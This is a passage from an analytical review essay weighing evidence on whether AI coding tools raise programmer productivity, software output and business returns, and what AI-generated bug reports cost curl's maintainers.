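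Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six of them take 95 minutes each and the other four take 30. The total falls from 1,000 minutes to 690, a saving of 31%. But if the developer keeps the four jobs that AI speeds up most out of the study, the researchers find a saving of only 5%. Randomly choosing which jobs are done with AI can't correct this, because the study compares only the jobs that people submit.

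Selection also continued after the coin flip, because some developers were less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI. One finished none of these jobs. If developers gave up mainly on the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too low, making the tools look less helpful than they were. Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a job had taken, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran.

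METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, but it assumes developers can predict which jobs AI will help with most. They held back the jobs on which they expected the most help, and in the first trial their expectations about AI were badly wrong.

TFD (2026), a blogger, re-analysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found an average time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on jobs where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers' expectations were by then at least partly right, although TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference. TFD also made a rough allowance for jobs and developers missing from the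 data, assuming that half were absent and that AI would have helped them about as much as it did in the best cases observed. This raised the saving to 20%, a figure TFD offers as an illustration of how strong the selection effect might be, not as a best guess.

### What people report about themselves

As trials became harder to run, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. In the results, published in May, the median respondent said that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording.

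The two questions differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build an interactive display of her data in one hour instead of ten. She has worked ten times as fast on that job, but if she wouldn't have built the display without the agent, she hasn't saved nine hours. Much agent use seems to be like this. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31% of respondents named speed on their usual tasks as the agent's main value, and 30% named work in unfamiliar code or technologies. Another 24% said that it let them explore or attempt more things.

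METR warns that even the answers about value may be too high. In its first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that finding, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They may have judged more accurately than the others, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined the claims of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see finished work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

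The respondents' memories look doubtful too. The median respondent recalled that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were losing time. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different people and the trial measured time rather than value. The sample was also unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't.

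Records of agent use avoid some problems of memory, but have their own selection effect. In another study, METR used a language model to read 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026, and to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates implied that the staff had worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as such an engineer would have. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit, because the model tended to give longer estimates than people did, and because people mostly use agents for tasks that suit agents. One staff member checked eight pull requests and would not have done about half of the estimated work without AI.

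Even a very large time saving on some tasks can mean a modest gain overall. METR (2026) examined an estimate that tasks take 80% less time, and so go five times as fast, when people use Claude for them. If such tasks make up 11% of all work, the formula from Brooks's argument gives an overall gain of about 10%. That formula assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of tasks. METR instead used a standard economic model in which people shift towards the tasks that have become faster, which gives a gain of about 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the jobs people bring to Claude probably benefit more than other jobs of the same type.

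### Perceived and measured gains across the literature

The gap between belief and measurement extends beyond METR's 16 developers. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), written for a software engineering conference in October, reviews 45 papers on AI coding assistants. It collects 167 results from the 27 papers that set out to study productivity and classifies each as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

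Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, 7% were negative and 17% showed no clear effect. Of those based on objective measures, 55% were positive, 14% were negative and 30% showed no clear effect. The share of positive results differed even more when Wittig and colleagues sorted the results by how carefully the original researchers had analysed them. It was 81% where researchers had only described a tendency and 54% where they had run a statistical test.

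Some of this gap may come from the questionnaires. People who disagree with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that it made no difference or that it made them slower, and researchers can't tell which. Wittig and colleagues also call their comparison exploratory, because many papers contributed several results, which are not independent of one another. The comparison also counts results without measuring their size, so a trivial saving counts as much as a huge one.

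More than half of the objective results in the review were positive, as were almost all the results about time, so the review doesn't support the view that the benefits are imaginary. These results also make METR's first trial look unusual. The review does give readers reason to trust a survey less than a timed trial. The papers were very hard to compare because they used 187 different measures between them, and the median paper on productivity discussed just one circumstance, such as a developer's experience, that might have affected its results. Junior developers generally seemed to benefit more, while the findings for senior ones conflicted. Gains tended to shrink as tasks became more complex.

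### Newer trials, and old code against new

Trials published in 2026 have not settled whether AI makes programmers faster. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (January 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 developers, most of them junior, worked with a Python library that was new to them. AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time, and the developers who had it understood less of the material afterwards, unless they had used it mainly to get explanations. This counts against the idea that AI reliably saves time on unfamiliar work, especially since Anthropic sells AI tools.

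*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, September 2026) reported on 50 designers and 50 product managers who tried to design parts of a digital product with or without Figma Make, a program that turns written requests into prototypes. Those with the tool took about 20% less time, and the product managers gained more than the professional designers. All the researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool. The 20% figure also covers only participants who finished the tasks. If the tool helped some slow workers finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would have raised the average for the group with the tool and hidden part of the benefit. If it caused some people to give up, the figure could overstate the benefit.

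*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026) describes a day on which robotics developers attempted six tasks, with two people using an agent on each task and two working without AI. The agent did not save time on any task. On one 30-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes. The team's leader rated the agent's solutions as worse on four of the tasks. With so few people, one slow developer could account for much of this, but the study shows that disappointing results didn't end with the tools of early 2025.

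Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues conjecture in *Vibe Coding*, a review from summer 2026, that AI speeds up work on new code but that the gains shrink or turn into losses on mature code. This would reconcile most of the conflicting results. Peng's web server was new, while METR's projects were about ten years old. *Echoes of AI* (Markus Borg and colleagues, 2025) also fits the conjecture. Its 151 participants, nearly all professionals, added a feature to a program of only about 2,000 lines, and the median time was 31% shorter with AI. Other developers later extended the code without AI, and their speed did not measurably depend on whether AI had helped to write it.

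Other evidence fits the conjecture less well. Microsoft and Accenture presumably maintain a lot of old code, yet their developers completed more tasks with autocomplete alone. The ten people who returned for METR's follow-up had all come from mature projects, and their estimate changed from a loss of time to a saving. Those data are unreliable, but they suggest that the age of the code may have mattered mainly because early agents could not handle it. METR's trial also can't separate the effect of the code's age from that of the developers' familiarity with it, because its participants were experts on old projects. As Michels and colleagues point out, nobody has designed a study to test the conjecture.

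### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would have to stop participants from choosing which jobs to submit. The leader of each project could draw up a queue of work in advance, including large jobs, and the developers would take the jobs in order. Researchers would then randomly assign each developer to work with or without AI for a few weeks at a time, instead of randomizing each job. METR has considered keeping each developer in one condition for the whole study, but expects more people to refuse and the results to be less precise. Switching developers between the two conditions would let researchers compare each person's work with and without AI. The fixed queue would keep developers from saving the hardest jobs for the weeks with AI.

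Participants would need good pay for the weeks they worked without AI tools. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. The figure is uncertain because METR had to estimate the salaries, but it suggests that $50 an hour was too little. The researchers would also have to count every task they assigned, including any that participants abandoned.

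During the weeks with AI, developers should be free to run several agents at once, which Denicola thinks is the best hope for saving time. He writes that with the tools available after the trial, he would give all nine of his AI jobs to separate agents at once and review one agent's code while the others worked. In METR's transcripts, the employee with the largest estimated time saving kept more than two agents running on average, while most of the others rarely had more than one. Running several agents would make it almost impossible to record the time spent on any single job, but the researchers could total each developer's hours over several weeks and see how far through the queue he or she had got.

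They would also need to check that the work done with and without AI was equally good. Reviewers who did not know which changes involved AI could grade them, and the researchers could record the faults found over the following months, which would also test Hotz's suspicion about plausible-looking code. To test the conjecture about mature code, they would have to recruit both experts and newcomers on old and new projects. The queue would contain only work that the project already wanted, so the trial would leave out the extra work people attempt because AI makes it easier. It also would not show whether a company ends up with more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that faster coding does not fully translate into more software.

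Such a trial would be expensive. The confidence interval for METR's 47 new recruits was 24 percentage points wide, and halving it would take about four times as much data. The trial would also have to be quick, because new tools can come out before the results do. Claude Code went on general release on 22 May 2025, after Denicola finished his last job for METR on 20 April and before METR published its result in July.

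## Whether faster coding leads to more finished software and business results

A programmer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily finish twice as many programs. Several studies from 2026 follow the work through review and release to the customer and find that the gains shrink along the way.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues have the most detailed evidence. Besides commits, they measured the output of the GitHub developers in their study at five other stages, ending with releases. Releases are the numbered versions a project packages for people to use. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each kind of tool, as a percentage of their earlier output.

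| Output | Autocomplete | Added by supervised agents | Added by autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Adding up the columns gives the paper's headline figures of about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Press accounts such as Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* compare the 180% with the 30%, as the paper's own abstract does. But the 180% includes autonomous agents, which have no release figure because they can't publish releases themselves. For autocomplete and supervised agents alone, the increase still drops sharply, from about 140% for commits to 30% for releases.

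The percentages are averages across developers, and they overstate the growth in total output because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% from supervised agents while the most active quarter gained 62%. For example, if one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits.

The release figure has a different weakness. The researchers had to leave out everyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. That removed most of the sample. For Claude Code, the analysis of commits covers 17,346 users, but the analysis of releases covers only 2,800. It therefore omits people who published their first program with an agent's help, and enthusiasts could fairly say that they are among those who gain most.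 Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Copilot's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex, perhaps because different kinds of people chose each tool.

The researchers' check for busy spells also leaves some doubt. Months after developers adopted Docker, a tool without AI that packages programs to run on any machine, their commits were still 23% higher. Docker may help, but if it doesn't, a bias of that size would account for much of the 36% increase for autocomplete and a smaller share of the 109% increase for supervised agents.

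### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. At each stage, a developer combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, for example by checking a set of files before committing them. If that effort doesn't grow, extra code is of limited use. Its usefulness depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, defined as the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which is fairly close to fixed proportions.

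A simplified example shows what this means. Let *A* be the AI's input, *H* the human input and *Y* the output, and give the two inputs equal weight:

*Y* = (0.5·*A*^−3 + 0.5·*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

The −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. With *A* and *H* both at 1, output is 1. The table shows output as *A* grows and *H* stays at 1, with two higher elasticities for comparison.

| AI input (*A*) | Output, elasticity 0.25 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
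|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2.00 | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the AI's input raises output by 21%, and no amount of AI raises it by more than 26%. (At 0.5 the formula is the same as Brooks's.)

The equal weights are only for illustration. Demirer and colleagues' best fit gives the previous stage's output a weight of about 0.75 and human effort about 0.25. The formula, applied at each stage after autocomplete's 228% gain in lines of code, gives gains of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured). That is a good fit, but the researchers chose two numbers to match five results, and they call their model highly stylised.

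Even with unlimited lines of code, the model gives only about 9.5% more releases. By this estimate, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gains possible from faster typing. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also have helped with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. The model gives enthusiasts some grounds for hope, because the bottleneck can move as agents take on more of the work.

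The ceiling also depends on human effort staying fixed at every stage, which the researchers assume because the full problem has no neat solution. Programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time checking it. If they raised *H* by half, the ceiling in the example would rise from 1.26 to 1.89. The measured figures already include any changes in how developers divided their time within 30 weeks, but a company may need longer to reorganise its work.

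### New apps without new users

A release on GitHub may never reach anyone, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four online stores. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play, after a long decline, bottomed out at about 42,000 a month in January 2025 and recovered to 60,000 by mid-2026. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

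Total use of the new programs did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months. These totals were roughly stable for Apple and Google Play apps and continued to fall for Chrome extensions. The proportion of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may be unable to find the good ones among so many others, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

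Demirer and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that the evidence rules out the main ways in which the additional apps could have benefited consumers. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. App stores also don't include software that companies write for their own use, or the small programs that people now make for themselves and never publish. The findings are strong evidence against a large increase in popular new apps, but weaker evidence about the value of software in general.

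### A company that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting their use. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

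The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they found that output rose to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time. Better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated to AI may have caused it, so the researchers can only place AI's contribution between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance, although He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

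The heaviest users of the AI tools roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. This supports the idea that AI helps more with new code than with old code, but the company's newer projects also used more modern technology.

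Developers don't seem to have met the order to double their pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features per developer rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole at the same level of AI use, so the additions weren't mainly routine maintenance. The researchers couldn't tell whether the faster growth in bug fixes came from developers fixing old faults or from AI introducing new ones, because they had no access to the company's bug records.

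Code review changed far more than the target showed. The company's total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 but its number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which reviewers left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Even so, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month.

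The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is a weak test of Hotz's worry about plausible-looking faults. Developers have to notice a fault before they undo the change, and fewer people were looking. The study also had no data on outages or on how hard the new code would be to maintain.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then it cost just under $20 per pull request, which is small next to an engineer's pay but more than ten times the figure nine months earlier. The study doesn't measure what the extra changes did for the company's customers, so it can't establish whether the spending was worthwhile. It also covers only one company, under nearly ideal conditions, and the researchers advise treating the result as an upper bound.

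### Microsoft's engineers

Microsoft's study of its own staff, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found a smaller but steadier gain. The company gave engineers access to Claude Code and to Copilot CLI, a similar agent from its subsidiary GitHub. The researchers took engineers who were using either tool in the second week of January 2026 and estimated what they would have produced without the tools, based on the output of colleagues who never used them. Through the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

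As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, so the adopters had not already been pulling ahead. The gain showed no clear sign of fading, since the drop from 29% in February to 20% in March and April was small enough to be chance. These engineers had been able to use Copilot in their editors for years, so the 24% gain is what the new agents added to older AI tools.

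A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. In weeks with three days of agent use, engineers merged 15% more pull requests than in weeks with none, and with five or more days they merged 50% more. These figures are less convincing because an engineer who is on holiday or in meetings all week uses the agent less and also merges less, whatever the agent's effect.

Microsoft sells AI tools, and its researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced their work. Their finding that weeks with Copilot CLI brought roughly twice the gain of weeks with Claude Code deserves particular caution, because Microsoft owns Copilot CLI and only buys Claude Code. The two tools' users may also have been doing different jobs. The researchers say that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers, and that a 24% increase in merged pull requests doesn't show whether the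 agents are worth their cost.

### The report that 95% of pilots fail

Most people who argue about the business value of AI have heard a much simpler number, which comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). The report was published by Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab and develops technical standards for AI agents. It draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

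The 95% seems to come from a chart showing that 60% of organisations had investigated an AI tool made for a particular business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, pointed out that a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, and that the 80% that never ran one can't have had a pilot fail. The report gives the equivalent success rate for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about 83%, but not for the task-specific tools.

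The evidence for a success rate of one in four is also weak. If the chart describes the 52 organisations in the interviews, 5% is two or three successes and 20% is about ten pilots. Ten pilots are too few to support either a discouraging conclusion about the world's companies or Wiblin's view that the result is "very impressive".

The report also uses several definitions of success. Under the chart, a tool succeeds if users or executives say it has caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. The summary describes the successful 5% as "extracting millions in value" and says that 95% of organisations get "zero return". A tool that saves its users an hour a week could fall short of a "marked and sustained" effect, and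 could easily fall short of millions in value, but its return isn't zero. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who read the document several times and still couldn't work out where the 95% came from. He called on the project to publish its data or retract the report.

Estrada (2025) brought the report to a wide audience in Fortune on 18 August. The article said that about 5% of pilot programmes achieved rapid growth in revenue, which is yet another definition. It also gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in the report. Readers could not easily check these figures, because the link to the report led to a form asking for their details. The next day the Nasdaq index of technology-heavy American shares fell 1.4% and shares in the software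 company Palantir fell 9.4%. Fortune (2025) named the report as a possible cause, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also just suggested that investors might be in a bubble, so it is unclear how much the report contributed.

Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, noted that investors had ignored similar findings before. The consulting firm Capgemini had reported in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. He added that NANDA might benefit from the idea that existing tools fail and agents are the answer, though he saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results. The MIT report does recommend NANDA's own technology. It attributes failure to tools that don't learn from their users and plays down model quality, although the people surveyed named output quality as their second most common obstacle.

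The report contains better evidence for sceptics than the 95% figure. Users described many custom tools as brittle and ill suited to their work, and one lawyer preferred ChatGPT to a contract-analysis product that had cost her firm $50,000. This is decent anecdotal evidence that vendors oversell specialised products. But the report also counts against the claim that language models are useless, since workers at more than 90% of the companies said they regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs.

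### Better evidence on firms and workers

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The survey ran in late 2023 and 2024 and covered 11 occupations, including software development. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the records showed no significant change in earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

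This is strong evidence that chatbots had not transformed Danish working life by 2024. It is weaker evidence about whether employers benefited, because a company can keep the whole gain from a faster worker without changing that worker's pay or hours. The surveys also came before supervised coding agents were in general use, so they don't measure the effects of those agents.

Surveys of executives are more recent but depend on opinion. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, with samples designed to represent each country's firms. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In a January 2026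 survey by the accounting firm PwC, 56% of chief executives said AI had neither raised revenue nor cut costs.

Other surveys report much better results. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) contrasts the 95% figure with a Wharton report, published ten weeks later, in which 75% of enterprises reported already having a positive return on generative AI. Such results depend on which firms the researchers ask and what executives count as a return. A manager who has just approved a large AI budget also has a reason to report a return. I trust the survey of 6,000 more than either of these figures because its sample is meant to represent ordinary firms, including those with little interest in AI.

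AI can make programmers much more productive while having only a small effect on the company as a whole. Suppose programmers account for 5% of a company's wage bill and AI lets them do 30% more work. The gain is worth about 1.5% of the wage bill, which an executive could easily miss in a year of changing prices and demand. Even at a software company, the gain may appear as lower costs instead of more products. The Federal Reserve estimate that AI has slowed the growth of software engineers' employment is consistent with this, but doesn't show that the companies produced as much with fewer people.

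### What would settle the question

A convincing study would have to measure what reaches customers and the full cost of delivering it. It should randomly assign AI tools to whole product teams rather than individuals, because a programmer with an agent makes more work for the colleagues who review the code. If only half of each team had agents, the extra reviewing would slow down both halves, so comparing them would capture the gain from faster writing but not the full slowdown from reviewing.

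Large companies already introduce new tools in stages, so they could draw lots to decide which teams go first. Beforehand, researchers would agree with each team on what counts as a finished improvement, such as a feature that a set number of customers still use three months later. They would then record how long each improvement took to deliver, what the tools and staff cost, and how many faults customers found. The trial would need to last at least a year, since the company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to reach its target and releases in Demirer and colleagues' data built up slowly.

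The claim that the gains from faster coding are lost in code review would be wrong for companies where teams with agents delivered more improvements that customers used, at a lower total cost for each and without more faults. If those teams merged many more pull requests but customers saw no difference, the sceptics would have a much better argument than the 95% figure. Revenue would be harder to use as a measure because it varies so much for other reasons. Researchers would probably need records from thousands of firms, linking their use of AI to their accounts as Humlum and Vestergaard linked it to pay.

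## What AI-generated contributions cost open-source maintainers

When an agent speeds up one programmer at a company but gives the reviewers more to do, the same employer gets the code and pays for the reviewing. Open-source projects usually have no such employer. Anyone can send in a bug report or a pull request, and AI can save the sender time in preparing it. A maintainer, who decides what goes into the project and is often a volunteer, still has to check whether it is any good.

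### Minutes to write, hours to check

The best-documented case is curl. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has worked on it full time since 2019 and regularly publishes figures on the reports it receives. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he puts the number of copies in phones, cars, televisions and other devices at perhaps 30 billion. His team therefore has to take seriously any claim that curl has a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit).

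*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk in October, analyzes a typical fake report. The fake attributes a crash that does not happen to a function that does not exist, and includes an invented debugger log as evidence. Anyone can use a language model to produce such a report with almost no effort. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four of the curl security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of expert time in total. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote, and some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for curl.

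Part of the imbalance is inherent in the task, because a sender needs only one plausible story about how the code could fail, while a reviewer has to rule out every way the report might be true before rejecting it. The sender also faces almost no consequences for a wrong report, but a reviewer who rejects a valid one leaves a vulnerability in billions of devices.

### The flood of false reports

By early July 2025, about 20% of the security reports submitted to curl that year were AI slop and about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. The other three-quarters included ordinary mistakes, harmless bugs and what Stenberg called "human slop". He often suspected that the human slop also came from an AI, but couldn't prove it. So AI slop doesn't fully explain why so few reports were valid.

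The project had paid for vulnerability reports since 2019 through a bug bounty, a standing offer of rewards, on the website HackerOne. Stenberg had considered it a success, with 81 genuine vulnerabilities found for just over $90,000. But the money now also attracted people who hoped a chatbot would find vulnerabilities they could report for a reward. He considered charging a fee that honest reporters would get back, but thought this would be hostile for an open project. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but they can open new accounts.

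In January 2026 Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) that curl would stop paying rewards for bug reports at the end of the month. Joshua Rogers, who had used AI to find many real bugs in curl, thought this was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but decided within weeks that this had been a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

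Then the slop almost disappeared. By April curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described genuine vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the AI reports began, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). In an informal social media poll by Stenberg, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. The end of curl's bounty can't have affected reports to Firefox, so better models probably explain much of the improvement.

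### Real bugs found with AI

Skilled people had been using AI to find real bugs in curl since the previous summer, while the project was still receiving AI slop. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) dates the first accurate report that seemed to come from AI to August 2025, when Google's Big Sleep team found a vulnerability. In September, Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with the code analyser ZeroPath. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle then reported another vulnerability, found with the company's AI tools, and later sent lists of his own. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October 2025, the curl team had by then worked through 809 suspected issues and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120.

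This surprised Stenberg because curl's developers already ran half a dozen conventional analysers and fixed everything they flagged. The new finds included a memory leak that had gone unnoticed for more than ten years and code that broke the rules of telnet, an old protocol for logging in to remote computers. A tool can detect the telnet error only if it has information about those rules. The AI tools also read source code without first building the program. Conventional analysers had never examined much of the code because people can build curl in so many configurations.

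His verdict was "more evolution than revolution". The project routinely fixes several hundred bugs per release, so another hundred was welcome but not shocking. He also admitted that he was uneasy about the energy these tools use and their training on other people's code.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release, saying it was too good at finding security flaws. A Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted only one, of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", but also that AI analysers find flaws significantly better than any earlier kind of analyser. By then, AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl in under a year.

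The first half of that verdict has held up less well. In May he had noted that curl's last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023. In October 2026 the project fixed another, which *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) calls one of curl's worst in a long time. It could let an attacker run code on a victim's machine, but only if the victim had a long run of bad luck. Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November 2026 credits Anthropic with finding it.

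A clean result from one of these tools is also weak evidence that the code has no bugs. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more. By the next day Aisle's system had produced 29 reports, and Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, counts six published vulnerabilities among the system's findings. Fort is advertising his own company's product, but Stenberg posted publicly at the time about both the empty results and the 29 reports.

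### Good reports are also a burden

Maintainers have not regained their time even though the reports have improved. By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday that month, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May. The table combines his figures for reports and confirmation rates with his 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report.

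| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 2 | 7 |
| Share that were genuine vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Reports per genuine vulnerability | 20 | about 7 |
| Expert hours per genuine vulnerability | 30–240 | 10–80 |
| Expert hours a week | 3–24 | about 10–84 |

On these assumptions, finding a real vulnerability took the team a third as much time as before, but its weekly workload more than tripled. The estimate of hours for 2026 is probably too low. According to Stenberg's slides, better reports take longer to handle, from hours to days each, because the team can't reject them just by spotting an invented function.

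In his weekly email of 5 June, Stenberg apologised for leaving pull requests unreviewed because he had been busy with the security reports. The week before, he had written that for the first time in his life his wife was worried about how much he worked.

Curl's users got many fixes in return. By mid-November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to a post in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the same number the bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025. Many of the new ones are trivial, though. Stenberg complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that AI models combine options in bizarre sequences that nobody is likely to use, and that people then report every oddity as a vulnerability.

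The clearest breakdown concerns reports from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that checks important open-source projects. In November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. The fix proposed in one of the rejected reports would have created the vulnerability it warned about. This was arguably a good result, since 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something worth fixing, but no user had complained of these problems and eleven were still waiting two weeks later. The team had also recently become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate isn't strictly comparable with the 15–16% rate in the spring.

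People who object to AI on principle have told Stenberg to ignore the vulnerability reports. He replies in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would betray curl's users. He no longer calls the reports slop, because they are usually correct, though far too long. All of the hundreds that curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Even minor vulnerabilities are hard to ignore, because someone else can enter them in the public catalogue of known flaws if curl doesn't.

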